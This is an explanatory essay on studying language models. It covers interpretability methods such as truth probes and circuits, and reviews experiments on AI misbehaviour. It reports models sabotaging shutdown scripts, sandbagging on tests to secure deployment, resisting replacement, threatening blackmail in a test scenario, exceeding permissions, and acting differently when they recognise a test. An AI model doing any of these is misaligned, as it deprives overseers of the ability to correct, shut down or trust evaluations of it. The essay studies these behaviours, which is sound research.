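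Google DeepMind counted a run as a failure if Gemini did anything except immediately request the next problem, including submitting answers early or looking at a file, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7% in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. A result of 100% does not rule out failure either, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini may also not have treated the threat as real. In 33% of the failures without an advance instruction, and 89% of the smaller number with one, its output expressed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

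Palisade's researchers had not themselves concluded that the models had a survival drive. As Live Science reports, they listed survival behaviour and unclear instructions as possible causes but said that these "can't be the whole explanation". They thought the most likely explanation was that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. When they used stricter instructions, telling the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", sabotage mostly became rarer, but o3 still sabotaged the shutdown and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%.

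In Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's stricter wording worked less well than the team's own. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to how people instruct them. They accept that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment is too noisy to measure. Grok 4's result is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because it is difficult to see what the stricter instruction left unclear. Palisade's explanation, a learned habit of finishing tasks, fits that result better.

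Two later tests support different conclusions. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project that repeated the experiment on o4-mini, with 100 runs per condition. The model sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room containing a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code, in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it.

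Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "self-preservation" means. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's write-up, one reader pointed out that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that worries people, and developers cannot write an overriding instruction for every situation. Someone replied that reasoning about the task in hand is different from a general tendency to stay running, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. Both sides could accept the plainer description that some models resist shutdown when it would interrupt a task and the instructions don't say which takes priority. They would then disagree about what the same models will do in other situations, which researchers can test.

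### When rewording makes a behaviour disappear

Concluding that confusion caused a behaviour because a clearer prompt removes it is risky, as a dispute about *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) shows. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson and Aditya, March 2026) describes a test in which a model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 kept its score at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, although it can score nearly 100%.

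Gerson and Aditya concluded that ambiguity fully explained R1's and o3's sandbagging, even though it looks like a model trying to secure its own deployment. R1's reasoning often quoted a sentence in the prompt about finding out whether it could be deployed, and inferred that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence, made the instruction file longer, and moved the rule about scores into a change log, with a note that it still applied. R1's sandbagging fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to zero.

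In the comments on a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That*, a researcher involved in earlier tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 also held back when the prompt lacked the confusing sentence, but not when a high score had consequences unrelated to deployment or to losing its abilities. He added that some combination of changes can almost always make a misbehaviour disappear. The reply defended the conclusion about R1 but conceded that the evidence on o3 was "far from conclusive", partly because outsiders cannot read o3's full reasoning.

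The change to the file is also a flawed experiment. Moving the rule into a log may have made the user's wishes clearer, but it may also have made the threat easier to overlook, which would reduce sandbagging even in a model that wanted to be deployed. A better test would keep the threat as prominent as before and change only what the user seems to want.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by comparing a model's choices in two roles. They show the model the same benchmark results for an old system and a slightly better new one, and ask whether to switch, once with the model playing the old system and once playing the new one. Their *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one and replacing it when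 it plays the new one.

Most of the 23 models scored above 40%. A model that answered by coin toss would score 25%, but it would also recommend against its own role just as often as for it, which the researchers almost never saw. When the models were also asked to judge as outsiders, their recommendations consistently tracked the ones they made in the new system's role. In the models with the highest scores, recommendations made in the old system's role often differed from the outside judgement, so the inconsistency came mainly from resisting replacement.

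Migliarini and colleagues say that their rate measures choices, not motives. A model could also argue for whichever system it plays, as a lawyer argues for a client. A low rate is ambiguous too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 3.5%, but when the researchers used real benchmark results, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which steers a small model's internal activity, also describes behaviour without inferring a motive to survive, calling a choice of "KEEP" over "STOP" shutdown avoidance.

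More behavioural work would have prevented the misreading of the shutdown results. All the evidence against a survival drive came from changing prompts and reading what the models wrote, which took far less effort than tracing a circuit. If someone had instead compared a model's activity in runs with and without sabotage, they might have found a feature that responds to unfinished work and named it after survival. But prompts alone may not be enough to determine what motivates o3. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that the organisation starts with behavioural experiments because they are easy to scale up, but that understanding why models act as they do will probably require tools that don't yet exist.

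### Probes for truth

Some researchers have tried to detect directly whether a model represents a statement as true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell gave a language model true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and trained a small network to classify them as true or false using the model's activations. The network was accurate, which suggested that the model represents truth internally. Other groups found that a simpler probe, using a single direction in the space of activations, also worked, and people began to speak of a *truth direction*.

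In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and another that doesn't need labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They ran the tests on LLaMA 30b, according to *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, could not reliably judge the same statements with "not" added. It had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

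Marks and Tegmark then showed that a probe can do much better if researchers train it on both kinds of sentence. A probe that had seen affirmative and negated statements on one topic also worked on other topics. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the first probes had failed. They approximate the model's activation on a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

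Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. t_P also separates true statements from false ones, but their order along it reverses for negated statements.

In affirmative sentences, p is +1, so true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P). A probe trained only on these will learn roughly the direction t_G + t_P. In negated sentences the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). To see how well the old probe does on them, one multiplies the two directions:

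(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero, and the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on the sentences it was trained on and useless on their negations, even though the model represents truth in both.

Bürger and colleagues could use t_G to separate true statements from false ones, whether affirmative or negated. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. The direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on German translations, and in several model families. A classifier built on these two directions was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models produced in more realistic situations.

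Later tests have found further limits. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when they had to compare right and wrong answers from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The performance of detectors based on activations improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney kept only models whose beliefs showed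 up in their reasoning.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A researcher who had first catalogued the ways models deceive would have had a reason to choose a narrower name than "lie detector".

Studying the models' behaviour first would have done less to prevent the probe's failure on negated sentences. The probe targeted an internal representation, and however well researchers had described the outputs of GPT-style models, its training sentences would still have lacked the word "not". The probe needed to be tested on a wider set of sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found where it stopped working by varying the input, as researchers also need to do when they study behaviour.

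It is hard to know when the statements have been varied enough. Friedman and Duede point out that "true", "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same sentences, so a probe meant to detect one may detect another. They mention a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, where probing the activations for black and white pieces gives very different results from probing for "mine" and "yours". No collection of statements can rule out every such alternative, but von Klinski and colleagues ask only for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with the obvious ones.

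### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

Although the GPT-2 study of indirect objects started from a clear description of the behaviour, later researchers found that some of its conclusions depended on choices that had little to do with that description.

One problem was the method of scoring the circuit. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's score, but Miller and colleagues (2024) showed that such figures are very sensitive to whether researchers remove whole components or only the connections between them, and whether they replace the missing activity with an average or with activity from another prompt. These choices can considerably change how well a circuit scores, so the 87% reflects the method as well as the circuit. Describing GPT-2's outputs more thoroughly would not have revealed this. Researchers need to report the score under several kinds of ablation, much as they should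 report a behaviour under several wordings.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the original account on different prompts. In that account, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. This procedure should fail when both names are repeated, but the circuit worked surprisingly well on prompts in which the indirect object occurs two or three times. The model reused all of the circuit's components and only added some connections between them.

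So the circuit's parts generalised better than the explanation of what they do. The researchers traced the unexpected success to a further effect that the simple procedure leaves out, in how the circuit handles the second mention of the subject. More behavioural work beforehand would have helped. GPT-2 still chose the right name in about three quarters of the original team's passages with doubled names. If the team had tried these at the start, they would have had a reason to doubt that the model relies only on which name occurs twice.

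### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A tool can also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing from text, so they had no abilities to explain, yet many of the resulting features looked meaningful. The researchers also had a language model describe features, and used an automated test to measure how well each description predicted when the feature was active. Features from random and trained networks got similar scores.

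One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network receives a different list of numbers for each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to, say, the word "Paris". A person reading the examples would find the feature clear and might conclude that the network has a concept of Paris.

This means that a readable description of a feature is weak evidence that training produced it, though the features in trained networks may still be real. The random network is a *null model*, a case in which the effect should be absent. The early probing studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe often lacked one too.

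Researchers can also check whether a feature affects the network's output. A feature in a random network could not pass the steering test that the OpenAI team used on GPT-4o, because the network produces gibberish with or without steering. But the untrained network is a more direct control, and it is easy to run. Even a careful description of a trained model's behaviour would not have shown that the autoencoder also finds readable features in untrained networks.

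### Is uneven geometry a defect?

In the dispute over anisotropy, by contrast, researchers agree that the vectors representing tokens point in a narrow range of directions in many models. The papers that Holtzman and colleagues cite disagree about whether this does any harm.

A small example shows how the crowding could be harmless. Adding (10, 10) to two arrows at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which point in almost the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, rises from 0 to 0.995. But the distance between their tips doesn't change, so anything that depended on their difference can still use it.

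The same holds for a model's predictions. To score a token, a transformer multiplies its final activation h by that token's output vector w. If every output vector contains the same extra part c, the score becomes

h · (w + c) = h · w + h · c

The last term is the same for every token. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so the model makes the same predictions even though its vectors look far more crowded. Real models may be more complicated, and crowding with another cause could be harmful. But we cannot tell whether crowding is harmful by measuring it alone.

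This case supports Holtzman and colleagues more than any of the others. To settle it, researchers would have to find poor outputs, such as rare words that the model confuses, then remove the crowding and see whether those outputs improve. They would not need a catalogue of everything the model does, and they could use the geometry to decide where to start looking.

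## Whether behaviour can single out a mechanism

Adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes the numbers inside a language model but not its predictions. Two networks can therefore produce the same output for every input and still differ inside. This is the basis of an objection to describing behaviour first. If different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, even a complete catalogue of a network's outputs is not enough to determine how it works.

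Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the dominant school, behaviourism, tried to explain what people do by stimuli and responses alone. Davies and Khakzar recount that it could not explain how people acquire language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and psychologists turned to mental representations. Unlike the behaviourists, Holtzman and colleagues want to find mechanisms, and their catalogue would be a better guide if it also ruled some mechanisms out. The clearest evidence on whether behaviour can do this comes from tiny networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input.

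### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition works like a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Their main network soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

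Inside the network, they found that it places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where the *frequency* k is the number of times the sequence of numbers winds round the circle. The network then uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of a and b, and compares the result with every candidate answer c. At one frequency, the score for c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At any one frequency, the right answer scores 1, but with p = 113 some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores high at one usually scores lower at the others. This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

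Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in some, so that those networks could not use it to multiply. These networks also learned to add, but by a different procedure, which the researchers named the Pizza.

The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all lie on the line between 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, and it needs only averages and absolute values to do so.

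The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. With an odd number such as 59, no two positions are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their midpoints lie very close to the centre. This adds a factor to the score:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

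The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With k = 1, it is 1 when a = b and about 0.03 when a − b = 29. It doesn't depend on c, so it shrinks every candidate's score by the same proportion, and the right answer still scores highest. Accuracy is therefore the same under both procedures. The margin between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's shrinks with the factor in the Pizza procedure but doesn't depend on a − b in the Clock procedure.

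Real networks combine several frequencies, which hides part of this pattern. One Pizza network used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives each frequency's factor, calculated from the formula, and the right answer's total score if all three count equally.

| a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Total for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
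| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

A pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is not nearly opposite at the others, so the network can still give the correct answer. But the total drops by more than two thirds, and someone who can see the logits can detect the drop.

### Telling the procedures apart

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*. They grouped the pairs by a − b, measured how much the right answer's logit varied within each group, and divided the average by the variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs almost determines the logit, while a value near 1 means the difference hardly helps to predict the logit.

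They also compared gradients, which measure how a slight change to each input's embedding would alter the output. The Pizza procedure averages the two embeddings, so its gradients should be the same for both inputs, while the Clock procedure's should generally differ.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the two gradients | 33% | 99% |

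Measuring the gradients requires access to the network's embeddings, but measuring distance irrelevance requires only its logits. The two networks give the same answers, but their behaviour differs considerably if it includes the logits. Much of the objection's force in this case comes from describing behaviour by accuracy, which is very coarse. A user who sees only the final answers, as with many commercial models, could not tell the networks apart on any of the 3,481 possible pairs.

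Removing all but one circle from the embeddings made the difference clearer. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy still did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Even the logits do not identify a single circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor of this form appears whenever a network combines the sines and cosines of its two inputs by addition and treats both inputs alike. Many circuits could do that, so the pattern identifies only a family of procedures. Some networks may also contain both Clock and Pizza circles. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in the main experiments arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers set the others aside by inspecting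 their embeddings, so they did not sort the networks by outputs alone.

The order of discovery is also awkward for anyone who wants to catalogue behaviour first. A researcher with a table of correct answers has no obvious reason to sort the logits by a − b. Zhong and colleagues did so because they were looking for departures from a procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found by studying a network's internals.

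Some researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are fundamentally different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both kinds of network approximate the same map from two angles to their sum, and differ only in the intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both narrow down the answer in a similar way. For example, one cluster of neurons in a Pizza network gives high scores to candidates about four apart. Other clusters use different spacings, and the right answer is where their high scores coincide.

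There may be only one mechanism at that level of description. But explaining why the logits depend on a − b in one network and not in the other requires the finer distinction.

### Rival accounts of permutation networks

Looking inside a network may not settle what it does either. Two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and had access to every weight and every possible input, but they came to different conclusions.

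The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one and then another always gives one of the 120. The network received two permutations, a and b, and had to output the result, ab.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns the permutations a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

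This account predicts the logits, so they could check that prediction without looking inside the network. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. They then reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and activations, and used ablation to check that the network relied on them.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. In their account, the network sorts permutations into sets called *cosets*, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5. The contributions of a and b to a neuron cancel when the result belongs to a particular set. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any permutation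 of five objects.

They say that most of the evidence for the matrix account, including the pattern in the logits, fits theirs too. The reason is easiest to see in the more important of the two families of matrices. There, the trace for abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, minus one. A network that simply counted those agreements would score every candidate one point higher than a network that computed the trace:

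| Candidate c | Score from the trace | Score from counting agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 4 | 5 |
| Agrees with it on two objects | 1 | 2 |
| Agrees with it on none | −1 | 0 |

That constant difference does not affect the probabilities, so no measurement of them could distinguish the two idealised procedures. Unlike with the Clock and the Pizza, measuring the output more finely does not help.

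Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks. Across 128 networks, reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, whereas reversing only one reduced it to zero. They also replaced the activation function, which turns negative values into zero, with the absolute value. The networks still answered perfectly, and their loss fell. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

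Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange small sets of vectors inside the network, much as the permutations rearrange objects. For a single neuron's response to one input, this property is equivalent to the two earlier teams' observations combined. Both teams' observations were correct, but neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together.

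Wu and colleagues also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their original results supported it less than they had seemed to.

For a stricter test, they wrote programs that use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation captures how the network works, the program should need less time than checking all 14,400 pairs. On 100 networks, the program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and took about a third as long as a full check. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of the 100.

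The researchers' own program also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100 networks, though all 100 had essentially perfect accuracy. When the researchers examined the networks without a guarantee, they found that many did not work as the explanation described. A failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated the explanation into a program badly. But a successful guarantee covers every input, which an intervention cannot do.

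The microprocessor study showed that researchers can have complete access to a system and still fail to explain it. The work on permutation networks shows that two explanations of the same network can both look well supported.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability could ever rule out all but one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data can determine it uniquely. They applied this idea to explanations of networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

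Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

They first ran each possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

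Then they started from the algorithm. They wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that could carry the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on more gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

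These totals overstate the problem, because many of the circuits overlap. The test for a circuit is also weak. It is a behavioural test of one part of the network, since it checks only whether that part gives the right outputs when run alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how a stronger test can distinguish circuits that produce the same output. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if X is 1 and A is forced to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, and only the circuit with both components matches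 the network in both tests.

GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when researchers remove the Name Movers, are a comparable case in a real model. However, the 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed a test by intervention, so intervention alone is not enough to single out a mechanism. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one predicts what the network will do and how to change it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but it does not establish which procedure the network uses.

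It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models, where nobody can list every candidate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the right answer leads the others by some margin, so that small differences between circuits do not change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in existing language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

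Some alternatives may differ in ways that the first test missed, in which case further tests could narrow the list. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the circuits it had found for the same behaviour and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable.

Networks can also differ in how they spread a computation across their parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that reliably carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation that lists particular units in one network would therefore be wrong about many of the others.

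### What errors can exclude in language models

Measuring outputs can rule out a mechanism that would have produced different results, but it cannot distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same results on every input. Interventions can distinguish some of those, but only if the accounts of each mechanism predict different effects. With either kind of evidence, researchers need accounts precise enough to yield different predictions.

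McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments on GPT-4 show how a large language model's errors can rule out a mechanism. A program that moves each letter back by a given number of places would work equally well for every shift. GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2, so it was not reliably using such a procedure. But several mechanisms could produce that difference, so it narrows the choice much less than the logits did for the Clock and the Pizza, where researchers had a formula for each procedure.

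A more specific test would compare the mistakes that two procedures should produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but explains its answers by describing the school method of carrying the one. If it answered 85 instead of 95 to 36 + 59, either a bad estimate or a missed carry could explain the error. But a missed carry always makes the answer too small and can happen only when there is something to carry, while a bad estimate could also give 105, or miss by ten on a sum such as 32 + 45. If errors like these were common, they would count against the explanation that the model uses the school method and sometimes misses a carry, and anyone could look for them without access to its weights.

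## Whether testing outputs can find everything a model does

Searching a model's sums for missed carries is useful only if the model adds the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Holtzman and colleagues gave a reason to expect this consistency in 2023, when they listed "no observer effects" among the advantages of studying generative models. They contrasted these models with Clever Hans, a horse who seemed intelligent because he read the reactions of the people watching him. A language model receives only its input, so if two people send it the same text with the same settings, each possible answer has the same probability for both, whatever they hope to see.

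The claim covers one input at a time. It doesn't imply that the prompts researchers write for tests resemble the ones users write. Holtzman and colleagues warn about "tells", details of style or content that give a model information the experimenter didn't mean to include. Such details can reveal that a prompt is a test. The claim is therefore compatible with the signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as fictional. If a real company had sent the same emails, the model would have been just as unlikely to threaten blackmail. But a real company's emails might have looked different, and the test doesn't show how the model would have responded to them.

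### Recognising a test

Models have shown signs of evaluation awareness since at least 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Claude 3 Opus commented on being tested during an information-retrieval task in 2024. Other researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could pick out alignment tests from transcripts and often say what the tests measured. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in Claude Sonnet 5's system card (the safety report released with the model) that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did.

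A model's remarks about being tested can make a test useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable.

A count of remarks may also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for these in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished a random conversation from a random test question more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At several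 other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing.

The models' answers rarely mentioned being tested. A second model classified 3,000 answers from each of the six models and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such a remark. For most of the models, the link between the probe's scores and these remarks was no stronger than for a random direction in the activations.

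Either the models recognise many more tests than they mention, or the probe responds to something else. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the latter. Models that could tell test transcripts from real ones mostly lost this ability when the researchers swapped the formats of the two. The best score after the swap was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Benchmark questions differ in format from what people type into a chat window, so a probe could separate them without detecting awareness. Heidari and colleagues checked that random directions separate the prompts less well, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe's direction tracks format.

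### Acting differently because of it

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. Researchers can measure this difference by changing the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same.

Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activity of four models. This raised the average score for evaluation awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, by 0.2 to 1.5 points across the models. The direction therefore affects what these models write about being tested. The experiment did not measure whether they also became more honest or careful.

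*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* comes closer to an answer. Steering several layers of a model with 8 billion weights changed its results on three tasks at once and moved the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no effect, and steering a single layer had very little.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a much larger model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic infers that the model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes suspicious requests, in which case this suspicion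 would help prevent misuse in real use too.

As thezvi remarks, finding out which reading is right should not be very hard. Researchers could suppress the same representations while the model responds to misuse requests from real users. If this also made the model more compliant, the representations would be helping it refuse such requests outside tests.

The measured effects of evaluation awareness are mostly small so far. Anthropic describes the effects in Sonnet 5 as modest, even though the model's internal activity largely separates tests from real use. Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail scenario changed more visibly, but researchers had written that scenario to provoke a dramatic choice. There is good evidence that evaluation awareness can change what a model does, but little evidence that it invalidates most test results.

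Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a perfect score harder to interpret. After its agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites evaluation awareness as one reason to doubt the company's alignment evidence. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

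### Behaviours with rare triggers

OpenAI's caution would be right even if no model could recognise a test. The small networks that learned modular addition had so few possible inputs that researchers could check them all. Nobody can check every input to a language model, and a sample of ordinary size will probably miss a behaviour that appears on very few inputs.

The table shows how quickly the odds get worse. It assumes that researchers draw their tests at random from the conversations people actually have.

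| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 10 |

In practice, researchers test where they expect trouble rather than at random, which greatly improves their odds of finding it if they guess well. But a severe test helps only when a researcher has some idea of what the trigger might be, and a trigger could be something nobody would guess, such as one particular string of 20 lower-case letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years.

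Evaluation awareness can create a similar problem even when the behaviour is common in real use. If a model does something only when a prompt doesn't look like a test, the researcher's prompts won't trigger it, even though every ordinary prompt does. The calculation in the table then doesn't apply, because the test prompts don't come from the same population as prompts in real use.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

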